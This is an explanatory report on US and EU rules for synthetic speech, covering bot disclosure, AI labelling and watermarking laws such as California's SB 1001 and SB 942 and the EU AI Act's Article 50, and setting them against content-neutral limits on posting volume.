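# Regulating synthetic speech: disclosure and labels, or content-neutral limits

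## Two kinds of rule for two kinds of harm

Synthetic speech is text, audio, images or video made wholly or largely by software. Examples include a chatbot's answers, a cloned voice on the telephone and a lifelike picture of an event that never happened. Software has made such material easy to produce and send, and governments and platforms have two broad ways of regulating it, which address different harms. They can write rules that depend on where speech came from, for example by requiring automated accounts to identify themselves. Or they can limit how often, how long or how widely anyone may speak, whether the speaker is a program or a person typing by hand.

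### The rules and their names

A bot is an account or caller whose messages a program produces or sends with little or no human action. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) defines bots somewhat more narrowly, as automated agents that initiate communication online or by phone. That leaves out software that only copies web pages or buys event tickets.

Bots and synthetic speech overlap, but they are not the same. A scheduling program that posts a press officer's own sentences every hour is a bot, but a law about AI content would not cover it because a human wrote every word. A student who pastes a chatbot's essay into a forum under her own name is posting synthetic speech, but a law about bots would not cover her.

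A provenance rule depends on where speech came from. One form is bot disclosure, a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, as when a customer-service chat window identifies the agent as an automated assistant. Another requires a visible label, a notice people can see or hear that AI made or altered a piece of content, such as the words "AI-generated" under a video. A third requires a machine-readable mark, which lets software detect the content's origin. The mark may be a hidden watermark, such as a faint pattern that an image generator spreads across the pixels of every picture, or signed metadata, a record of origin that travels with the file. A platform that finds the mark in an upload can then add a visible label.

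A content-neutral limit restricts the rate, length, volume or reach of speech, whatever its subject or viewpoint. Examples include a forum's posting cap of ten posts a day per account and a newspaper's word limit of 200 for letters. WhatsApp has a forwarding limit: once users have forwarded a message five or more times, the next person can pass it on to only one user or group at a time. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023), who want governments to slow online communication by design, class this limit as content-neutral because it covers all messages. WhatsApp can apply it without knowing what a message is about or whether a person wrote it.

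### Deception and flooding

Deception harm occurs when a listener mistakes a machine for a person, or its output for a real recording. Lamo and Calo give the example of automated callers that deny being automated and pose as the US tax authority. A single call can cost the victim money, but it works only while the victim believes it.

Flooding does harm through the quantity of messages, whether or not they deceive anyone. Bots can fill a hashtag with so much nonsense that the people using it can no longer find one another's posts, even if they know the nonsense comes from bots.

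In 2017 a flood of this sort reached the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, as it prepared to repeal its net neutrality rules. Those rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. Federal agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations, and the FCC received a record number on the repeal, more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's investigation found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to an Associated Press report (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

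Most of the fake comments came from two sources. Broadband for America, an industry group that favoured repeal, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them, about fifty cents each. A 19-year-old student in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, and investigators could not trace a further 1.6 million on that side. The student used automated software and made-up names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Axios also reports that the industry group hired six marketing firms to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but the firms instead fabricated comments under real consumers' names. One contractor took names and addresses from a data breach, and another used a text-generation program to write more than a million comments, according to ITPro's *Most comments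 in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies themselves had direct knowledge of the fraud.

The false comments on the two sides, about 8.5 million against 9.3 million, nearly cancelled out in the count. But they made the record useless as a measure of opinion, because they outnumbered the roughly four million remaining comments by more than four to one. Millions of comments were also deceptive, since they carried the names of people who had not written them. But the industry campaign was buying quantity. In internal documents, it described giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

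Neither a simple disclosure duty nor a cap would have done much here. People who forge names will also omit a required notice, and a limit of one comment per person fails when every fake comment uses a different name. The Attorney General's recommendations focused on how comments are submitted. Agencies should adopt technical safeguards against unauthorised bulk submissions and hold advocacy groups and their vendors accountable for what they send on other people's behalf.

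The 2017 campaigns were also clumsy. Schneier on Security's *‘Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (2021) said this was why they were detected, and predicted that AI would soon produce comments that pass as genuine. A case in southern California now looks like a step in that direction. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a 2026 *Los Angeles Times* report, the region's air quality agency received more than 20,000 emails against a plan to put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Its tools can write a custom letter for each sender, which would remove the easiest sign of a mass campaign, thousands of identical texts. The agency usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, so 20,000 swamped it, just as 22 million swamped the FCC.

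It is unknown how many of the emails were fake. The agency's staff wrote to a small sample of the senders, and of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. Five replies are too few to support an estimate for 20,000 emails, and CiviClick did not answer questions about how it had used AI. Its chief executive attributes the total to outreach to more than half a million people. The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five, and agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly played a part. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and the consultant behind the campaign counted nearly 40 local governments among the opponents, so the evidence does not fully support the word "swayed" in the headline.

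### One campaign under each rule

Suppose an organiser runs 1,000 automated accounts, each posting 40 messages a day about a ballot measure. Other users see 40,000 messages a day from what appear to be 1,000 voters.

A disclosure rule, if the organiser obeys it, puts a notice on every account. Readers stop mistaking the posts for their neighbours' opinions, which removes most of the deception harm. But all 40,000 posts still fill the search results for the measure, push other people's posts down the page and raise any count that the platform uses to pick trending topics. Lamo and Calo make the same objection to disclosure laws, arguing that many of the harms bots do come from their scale and remain after the bots are identified.

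A cap of ten posts a day for every account, with no disclosure rule, cuts the total number of posts from 40,000 to 10,000. This helps anyone trying to read about the measure, but the remaining posts carry no notice and readers still take them for human. The number of apparent supporters also stays at 1,000, so the cap may do little to hinder the campaign if the organiser's aim is to make the measure look popular. Only the two rules together leave 10,000 labelled posts, and so reduce both harms.

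All of this assumes that the organiser obeys the rules. An organiser who wants to pass for 1,000 voters has every reason to leave the notice off, and the disclosure rule then does nothing until somebody detects the bots. The organiser can also get around the cap without breaking it by opening 3,000 more accounts, which brings the total back to 40,000 posts a day and the number of apparent voters to 4,000. A cap per account therefore works only as well as the platform can limit how many accounts one person opens. One proposed remedy is proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to one real person without revealing who it is.

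The other content-neutral limits would barely affect this campaign. Forty short posts fit under any ordinary word limit, and a forwarding limit restricts only the copies that other people forward.

### The First Amendment in outline

In the United States, the First Amendment's Free Speech Clause largely determines what a legislature may do about such a campaign. The clause restricts the government but not private platforms. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), two producers sued the private operator of Manhattan's public access television channels for suspending them over the content of their film. The Supreme Court held that the operator was not a state actor, so the clause did not limit its choices. Likewise, a social media company can cap posts at ten a day or label every bot without violating its users' First Amendment rights. A statute requiring the company to do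 so is government action, so the company or its users can challenge it in court.

The outcome then depends largely on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) sets out the distinction. A law is content-based on its face if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A law that looks neutral still counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people say, or adopted it because it disagreed with their message. A statutory cap of ten posts a day, whatever their subject, would be neutral on its face. The same cap on only posts about ballot measures would be content-based, even if it treated both sides alike, because it would single out a topic.

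Content-based laws are presumptively unconstitutional and face strict scrutiny, so the government must prove that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Since 2015 the Court has applied this test strictly to laws that sort speech by subject. It restated the presumption in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a talk therapy case described in Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*. Content-neutral laws usually face intermediate scrutiny. Such a law stands if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. For limits on the time, place or manner of speaking, courts also ask whether speakers still have ample other ways to communicate.

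The two tests sound alike but differ greatly in practice. Strict scrutiny is very hard to satisfy, while intermediate scrutiny gives government more room, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*. Frischmann and Benesch quote the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick's rule of thumb that almost all laws fail strict scrutiny and almost all pass intermediate scrutiny. Recent cases mostly fit this rule. A Texas law requiring websites to verify their visitors' ages survived intermediate scrutiny in the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* because it burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally. The law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States is a partial exception. A federal appeals court upheld that law even while assuming that strict scrutiny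 applied, and the Supreme Court then upheld it under intermediate scrutiny.

Content-neutral limits thus start with an advantage in American courts. The legal status of provenance rules is less settled. A duty to post a notice compels speech, and Lamo and Calo argue that a duty covering all bots would fit the government's aims badly. Such a rule also singles out one class of speaker. Under *TikTok*, speaker-based distinctions trigger strict scrutiny when they reflect a preference about content, but not when some special characteristic of the speaker justifies them. A defender of bot disclosure could argue that automation is such a characteristic, but the Court did not consider the point and stressed that its holding was narrow.

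### Enforceability and overblocking

A rule that would survive in court may still be a poor one, and two measures help to compare the candidates.

A rule is enforceable to the degree that whoever administers it can find breaches with a manageable amount of work and impose consequences on the person responsible. Breaches of a posting cap are easy to find, since a platform only has to count the posts in its own records. Imposing consequences is harder if the person responsible holds 4,000 accounts under invented names. Breaches of a bot disclosure rule are harder to find, because the platform has to establish that a program is running an account that carries no notice, and its records may contain only indirect signs of that, such as posts at all hours of the night.

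Overblocking means removing, labelling, demoting or deterring lawful speech that the rule was not meant to reach. It is inherent in a cap, because the same limit applies to everybody. Lamo and Calo mention a Twitter account that automatically reports every earthquake of magnitude 5.0 or greater. With a limit of ten posts a day, it would have to stop partway through a long series of aftershocks, when people most want its reports. A volunteer answering neighbours' questions during a flood would reach the same limit.

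Under a disclosure rule, overblocking comes from mistakes about who is a bot, and even a small error rate can produce a lot of it. Suppose the platform in the ballot example has one million human users besides the organiser's 1,000 bots, and its detector catches every bot but wrongly flags one human in a hundred. It will put a bot notice on 10,000 people, ten for each real bot. A mistaken notice also harms a person more than a cap does. The volunteer can post the eleventh answer tomorrow, while readers may discount everything posted by someone who wrongly carries a bot notice.

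## California's bot disclosure and AI labelling laws

California passed the first American law on bot disclosure, Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. Legislators feared that people would be mislabelled as bots, so before passing the bill they removed almost every provision that could have caused this, which also greatly narrowed its reach. The state has since passed laws on marking AI-made pictures, video and sound, and on AI-generated actors in advertisements.

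### The terms of SB 1001

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California only if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user's purpose must also be to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election.

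The law defines a bot as an automated online account for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, this wording excludes holiday auto-replies and scheduled tweets, where a person wrote the message and software only sent it. A court could decide either way on whether the law covers a chat window on a shop's website, which may not be an "account" in the ordinary sense. The law also defines "person" to include corporations, so a company could argue that its bot's posts are the result of a "person", namely the company. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the law with little effect.

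The law's ban applies to anything "online", which means any public-facing website or app of any size. EFF describes the law as limited to platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, and so does an essay on bot labelling from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University. But that figure is part of the definition of "online platform", and the only operative clause that uses this term is the exemption for platforms' service providers. The ban can therefore cover a deceptive sales bot on a shop's site with 5,000 visitors a month, but not an automated telephone call.

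The law imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms", including web hosts and internet providers. Only the person using a bot has to comply, so a social network need not look for bots, label them or respond to reports about them.

Someone who discloses that an account is a bot is not liable under the law, whatever their motive, as long as the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) points out that the statute does not define "clear and conspicuous" and refers businesses to federal guidance. Earlier drafts did define the term, requiring, for example, that a notice on a video stay on screen for at least four seconds.

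The required state of mind is the hardest element to interpret. The Knight essay, which otherwise recommends the law as a template, criticizes the wording as unclear about whether there is one intent requirement or two. If there are two, a prosecutor must show that the operator meant to hide that the bot was a machine and also meant to deceive people about the content of its messages. A bot that passes for human but tells the truth about its product would then be legal.

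### Three cases

Suppose an online mattress shop runs its chat program through an account called Emma, with a photograph of a smiling woman. A customer asks whether the mattress is any good, and the program replies that she has slept on one for two years. This breaks the law on either reading of the intent requirement, because the shop has presented the bot as a person and made a false claim in order to sell a mattress. If Emma only quotes accurate prices and delivery dates, the shop is liable on only one reading. It can avoid the question by putting "automated assistant" at the top of the chat. It may also avoid liability if human staff write a good part of Emma's messages, because the account is then no longer a bot.

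California's bot disclosure law usually does not cover satirical bots. In a letter opposing an early draft, EFF (2018) gave the example of a Twitter bot that makes fun of people who cannot resist arguing, even with a machine. The joke depends on people not knowing it is a bot, so its creator does intend to mislead them, but the law does not apply because the bot is not meant to sell anything or influence votes. It is less clear whether the law covers a bot that poses as a candidate's most gullible supporter in the week before an election, since its creator may hope to influence votes. The creator could argue that nobody was supposed to believe the posts, which is easier to argue the sillier they are.

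California's bot disclosure law does not cover a person who posts AI-written text herself. If a campaign volunteer asks a chatbot for fifty posts about a ballot measure and pastes them into her own account one at a time, the posts are the result of a person, so her account is not a bot. The same is true if she uses accounts under invented names. Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, opposed the bill because it left out accounts run by hand. It argued that most fraudulent accounts were probably not fully automated, and gave the example of one person running 100 accounts as a full-time job. It wanted the bill to target artificial amplification, whether by software or by hand.

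SB 1001 leaves another large gap because it covers bots used for only two purposes, selling something and influencing an election. The fake comments that flooded the FCC in 2017 had neither purpose, nor did the emails to southern California's air quality agency. The law would not have covered either campaign even if bots posing as people had sent every message.

### How the platform duties disappeared

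The bill was originally much broader. The March 2018 version would have made it unlawful to use any bot with the intention of misleading people, whatever the purpose, unless the bot disclosed what it was. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), an analysis written for a hearing that April, platforms with 50 million or more monthly US visitors would also have had to let users report suspected bots. Within 72 hours of a report, the platform would have had to investigate and decide whether to label or remove the account. Every two months, it would have had to send the Attorney General a summary of the reports and its responses.

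The sponsor, Senator Robert Hertzberg, had reasons to involve the platforms. The committee's analysis cites a *New York Times* investigation of Devumi, a company that had sold more than 200 million Twitter followers to over 200,000 customers, using at least 3.5 million automated accounts. At least 55,000 of these accounts used the names, pictures or other details of real people. Investors judge social media companies by their number of active users, which gave the platforms a motive to tolerate such accounts.

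Business groups and civil liberties groups objected to the scheme for different reasons. Techwire's *Senate OKs Bill Targeting Social Media Bots* reports that critics worried about the burden on website operators, and that opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations CompTIA and TechNet. EFF objected that the scheme would silence people. A platform cannot see who is typing, so it has to guess from signs such as an account's internet address, mouse movements or the timing of keystrokes. These signs are misleading for people who use privacy tools such as VPNs, and for disabled people who dictate their posts with speech-to-text software. Some accounts, called "centaurs", are run by a person and a program together and fit neither category.

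The deadline would have made the errors worse. EFF argued that a platform with 72 hours to act would have little reason to have a human check each case, since taking the account down would satisfy the law. Anyone who disliked a speaker could file reports to try to get the account removed. The Knight essay compares the scheme with American copyright law, under which platforms commonly remove material on request because checking the complaint is riskier and more expensive. A wrongly labelled person who appealed would probably have to prove their identity, so anonymous speakers would lose their anonymity or their accounts.

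These predictions can't be tested because the scheme never took effect. The draft was also milder than its critics made it sound. It told platforms to decide "whether or not" to label or remove an account, so a platform that investigated and left the account alone would arguably have complied. But the incentive EFF described was real, because leaving a bot up could bring complaints from the Attorney General, while removing a person would bring complaints only from that person.

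The California Legislature's draft of June 21, 2018 met the critics' objections by removing the reporting system, the 72-hour deadline and the reports to the Attorney General. It also limited the ban to sales and elections, which excluded most parody and art bots. The draft dropped the user threshold and instead limited the definition of a bot to accounts "on an online platform". The final text restored a threshold, now set at 10 million users, but removed those words from the definition. These changes probably explain why even the bill's well-informed supporters misread its scope.

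Consumers Union sent its letter on August 30, 2018, asking legislators to hold the bill until the next session. The Assembly passed it the same day, 64 to 14, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, 32 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1001* (2018). Governor Jerry Brown signed it on September 28.

### Who has enforced it

SB 1001 contains no enforcement clause, which was another of Consumers Union's complaints. It has to be enforced through California's general consumer statutes, mainly the Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over any unlawful business practice. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, those who can sue are the Attorney General, district attorneys, certain county and city lawyers, and any person who has lost money or property because of the practice. The law firm Perkins Coie reports in *Do You Have to Disclose When Your Users Are Interacting*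 (2024) that the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The firm describes this power as express, but SB 1001's text does not grant it.

The Unfair Competition Law works better for enforcing the bot law's commercial provisions than its electoral ones. A customer who bought the mattress because of what Emma said has lost money and can sue, but a voter fooled by a bot usually has not lost money and so cannot. It is also doubtful that a volunteer's election bot counts as a business practice. If it does not, even the Attorney General would struggle to use the Unfair Competition Law against it.

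No enforcement action under SB 1001 by the Attorney General or a local prosecutor has come to light in the more than seven years since it took effect. In the one known private case, customers of the weight-loss app Noom brought a class action in federal court in New York in 2020. According to Truth in Advertising's *Noom Weight Loss App*, they alleged, among other things, that Noom promised personalised plans from human coaches and then sent them messages from bots. Noom denied the allegations.

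The bot law played a small part in the case. Noom's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2021) complained that the customers had pleaded 279 counts across 915 paragraphs, and only one of them, Count 4, was the bot disclosure claim. The parties settled in early 2022, for $56 million according to Perkins Coie or $62 million according to Matosian and Groves (2022), in *Noom Settlement Showcases Potential Pitfalls on Auto Renewals*. As that title suggests, the dispute was mainly about how Noom enrolled people in subscriptions that renewed automatically. The settlement is therefore poor evidence that SB 1001 can be enforced effectively, and it ended the case before any trial of the bot claim.

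The lack of cases does not prove that the law has failed, because many companies may have added a notice to their chatbots on legal advice like Akin Gump's in 2019. But a prosecutor would have to find an undisclosed bot without the platform's help, identify its operator and prove what the operator intended. Until a court decides whether the law requires proof of one intent or two, a careful prosecutor would plan to prove both.

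### AB 410, the attempted repair

In February 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced a bill to widen the law. As amended that April, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) (AB 410) would have kept the 2018 ban, which requires intent and applies only to sales and elections, and added a separate duty without those limits. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed in its first message to a person that it was a bot, answered truthfully if the person later asked, and never tried to mislead anyone about its identity.

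The bill also changed the definition of a bot. The new definition covered an "account or application", which settled the doubt about whether chat windows counted, and expressly included accounts that post the output of generative AI. It applied only where a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, which excluded cartoon characters in video games. The bill deleted the exemption for platforms' service providers, so a platform running its own bots would have had to disclose them.

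AB 410 would have let the Attorney General, district attorneys, county counsel, city attorneys and city prosecutors sue for an injunction or for $1,000 per violation. The bill did not define what counted as one violation. If each conversation without the required disclosure counted as one, a bot that held 5,000 of them would have cost its operator $5 million.

Prosecutors would have found the new duty far easier to enforce than the ban, because a transcript without a notice would be most of the evidence they needed. But the new duty lacked the ban's intent and purpose elements, which also protect lawful speech. Under AB 410, the satirical bot would have to open every argument by announcing that it was a machine, which would spoil the satire. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) records EFF's objection that a duty covering all bots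 serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment, a claim the committee called debatable. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, worried that listing AI output separately from posts "not the result of a person" might imply that an AI was a person, and the committee changed the wording to "human being".

This law also would not have covered the volunteer who pastes chatbot text by hand. Its duties applied only to bots that communicate autonomously, and the committee explained that "autonomously" exempted systems with some form of human oversight. An operator could presumably have tried to use that exemption by hiring someone to click "approve" on each message.

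The bill had little open opposition. Microsoft supported it, and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2 on June 3, 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 13 to 0 in July and sent it to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills' costs to the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), the committee's staff warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts, at about $10,500 for each eight-hour court day, while the Department of Justice expected no significant cost. On August 18 the committee moved the bill to its suspense file, where bills that would cost the state money await a later decision. On August 29 it held the bill there, so AB 410 did not reach the Senate floor. The bill's published history gives no reason.

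Some of its content has returned in narrower form in AB 1609, a customer service law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, starting on January 1, 2027, the law will bar businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. If the mattress shop belongs to a company of that size, it will no longer be allowed to present Emma as human. A smaller shop will still be subject only to SB 1001.

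### The AI Transparency Act

While SB 1001 regulates accounts, the California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) regulates the content that AI systems produce and places duties on the companies that make those systems. Newsom signed it in September 2024. AB 853, an October 2025 amendment, delayed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026 and added duties for platforms.

The Act covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. It applies to images, video and audio but not to text, so the 40,000 daily posts in the ballot measure example would need no mark even if a large company's chatbot had written every one. Products that offer only video games, films, television or similar material that users did not create are also exempt.

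A covered company has three main duties. It must offer a free public tool that lets anyone submit a file or web address to check whether the company's own system made or altered the content. It must give its users the option of adding a visible label, which the Act calls a manifest disclosure. It must also put a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, in everything the system makes. The hidden mark must give, directly or through a link, the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. Both disclosures must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is feasible.

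Users can choose whether to add the visible label. Someone who makes a fake photograph of a flooded polling station to keep voters at home will decline it. The picture still carries the hidden mark, but voters cannot see it. To find it, they would have to suspect the picture, guess which company's system made it and submit it to that company's tool, since each tool only has to recognise its own company's output.

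AB 853 is meant to close that gap. From January 1, 2027, it applies to social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. These platforms must check content for origin data that follows a widely adopted technical standard and let users see what it shows. They may not knowingly remove the data. From the same date, websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required marks. From 2028, camera and phone makers must include an option in new devices to mark genuine recordings as such.

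The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, and unlike under SB 1001, they do not have to prove anyone's state of mind. An investigator can generate an image and test it for the mark in a few minutes, but how well companies comply and whether the marks survive ordinary handling are separate questions.

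The Act is thus easier to enforce than the bot law because it binds large, identifiable companies, but a person who spreads a fake photograph does not violate it by posting the image. That person can also use a system too small for the Act to cover, such as one with 900,000 users, or run a model on a private computer with the marking code removed. A company that licenses a covered system must require the licensee to keep the ability to add the hidden mark, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. Revocation does little about a copy that someone has already downloaded.

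The Act should block little lawful speech. Its hidden mark does not change how an artist's picture looks, and the duty applies whatever the picture is about. AB 2655 and AB 2839, California's 2024 laws on deceptive election content, applied only to certain subjects, and a federal court struck them down. The risk of overblocking will come in 2027, when platforms start to show the origin data. Viewers may then discount a real photograph because its owner edited it with an AI tool.

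### Synthetic performers in advertisements

New York and California have also passed laws requiring visible labels on advertisements that use AI-generated people. New York's law took effect on June 9, 2026. ABC News' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026) reports that an advertiser who fails to disclose a synthetic performer conspicuously faces a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. In September 2026, Newsom signed California's version, SB 1050, which the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*.

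The clearest difference between the two laws is that New York exempts audio advertisements and California includes them (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A radio advertisement read by an invented AI voice therefore needs a notice in Los Angeles but not in Buffalo. New York also exempts advertisements for films, series and games that use synthetic performers, and advertisements that use AI only to translate. California's duty applies where an advertisement "prominently includes" a synthetic performer, so a synthetic face in a crowd should not require a notice.

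California's definition covers only figures that viewers cannot recognise as an identifiable person. An AI copy of a famous actor is instead a form of impersonation. Tobey and colleagues describe a separate bill, SB 1111, that extends the state's existing impersonation laws to such copies.

These laws should be easier to enforce than SB 1001, because an advertisement usually identifies the company behind it and the state does not have to prove intent to deceive anyone about the product. They are also meant to protect actors' jobs. SAG-AFTRA was the New York law's biggest supporter, and Governor Kathy Hochul said the law "respects our creative workforce" as well as protecting consumers. The main objection came from the American Association of Advertising Agencies, which predicted uncertainty about compliance. The New York State Broadcasters Association welcomed the exemptions but thought the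 definition of a synthetic performer was too broad. A $1,000 penalty is unlikely to worry a national brand, but it might matter to a small business that bought a cheap AI-made video without asking how it was made.

### Federal bills

Congress has considered bot labelling but has not enacted a general duty. The fullest proposal was Senator Dianne Feinstein's Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2019. It would have barred candidates and political parties from using software meant to impersonate human activity online, and directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write rules making social media companies require users to disclose their bots. According to Reason's *6 Terrible New Tech Bills in Congress* (2019), each company would also have needed a process to "identify, assess, and verify" whether a program was running an account.

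Feinstein's bill included the platform duty that California had struck out a year earlier, and in some respects broadened it. California's draft had platforms wait for a user's report, while Feinstein's would have had them set up their own checks. Her bill also defined bots more widely. The Knight essay warns that "automated software program or process intended to impersonate or replicate human activity online" could cover scheduled tweets, auto-replies and dictation software for disabled users. The bill told the FTC to define the phrase broadly enough to cover future technology, but did not tell it to keep the definition narrow enough to exclude ordinary tools. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine hostile to the whole bill, predicted a crackdown on harmless scheduling tools while malicious operators ignored the rules.

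Like SB 942, the later AI Labeling Act of 2023 would have placed the duty on developers rather than platforms. The bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy, would have required companies that make generative AI systems to build clear notices into AI-made images, video and audio, and to have chatbots identify themselves as AI. It would have made the visible label mandatory, whereas California lets the user decide whether to include one. Congress passed neither bill.

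## The EU AI Act's duties to disclose, mark and label

The European Union put its rules on bot disclosure, machine-readable marks and visible labels into Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, whereas California has spread its rules over several statutes. Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. It covers text, images, video and sound, and authorities can enforce it without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

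The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that drafts articles with ChatGPT is a deployer. Companies outside the EU have the same duties if they offer their systems there or direct the output at people there. Social networks, web hosts and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are neither providers nor deployers, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation of the Act.

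### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. This bot disclosure rule binds whoever makes the software, whereas SB 1001 binds whoever uses the bot. Suppose the mattress shop with the chat program Emma also sells in Germany. If it licenses the program, the software company has to build in the notice. The shop has that duty only if it commissioned or modified the program and runs it under its own name.

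The European Commission considers one prominent notice at the start usually enough. A chatbot can open with "You are interacting with an AI system", and a telephone system can say something similar at the start of a call. A line in the terms of service does not count. Introducing a chatbot as "your shopping assistant" would not satisfy the rule either, because "assistant" is ambiguous. The Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or to become attached, as with financial advice or AI companions. The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as making bookings, must also disclose whom they are acting for, although this is not in the article's wording.

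The duty applies only to AI systems capable of a two-way exchange. It does not cover out-of-office replies or chat programs that follow fixed rules, and it probably does not cover a program that posts stock slogans from 1,000 accounts and never answers anyone. It does cover an AI bot that replies to people on a social network. If a customer-service worker uses AI to draft an answer, reviews it properly and sends it herself, the customer is dealing with a person and needs no notice. But the possibility of a human stepping in does not remove the duty, so an operator could not avoid it by having someone approve answers without reading them.

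Providers need not give notice in two cases. The first is when the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 50*, the Act's text as amended in July 2026. The guidelines limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers, or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A chatbot open to the general public will seldom qualify, because its users include children and others who may not realise it is AI. The second is when the law authorises the system for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, as with an AI agent working undercover. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself as AI.

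### Marks made by providers

The second paragraph requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and ensure that software can detect the material as AI-made or AI-altered. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art. In practice, people must be able to understand the result of a check, detection must work across different companies' systems, the marks must withstand alteration and attack, and the detector must be accurate. Unlike California's AI Transparency Act, the paragraph covers text and applies to providers with any number of users.

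Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, or of changes that do not substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission treats spelling correction, noise removal, face blurring and translation as exempt. Summaries must be marked, and so must photographs from which AI has removed a person in a way that changes the meaning. The marking duty does not cover source code or very short outputs such as single words, and the exception for criminal investigations applies here too.

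The rules on marking and labelling can be awkward to apply to translation. A machine-translated news article needs no hidden mark, but the guidelines imply that it needs a visible label unless a person has reviewed it. They give a reviewed translation as an example of text that needs no label.

Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when a system uses biometric data, such as images of their faces, to infer their emotions or sort them into categories.

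### Labels added by deployers

The fourth paragraph requires visible or audible labels on two kinds of content. One is the deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The deployer must label a deepfake even if nobody intended to mislead. People must be able to notice the label without a tool, so a hidden mark is not enough.

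The European Commission reads "existing" in the definition of a deepfake to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic face belonging to nobody can therefore count as a deepfake, while a video of talking mice does not. This broad reading suits the purpose of preventing deception, but it stretches the wording, and the Court of Justice could reject it.

The duty is lighter for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose a deepfake in such a work, such as a satirical video of a minister, but in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. If a work both informs and entertains, the Commission applies the ordinary rule. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* by Garina (2026) notes that there is still no detailed guidance on what the lighter notice should look like.

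The other kind of content is AI-made or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This covers a weather service's AI-written storm warning, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

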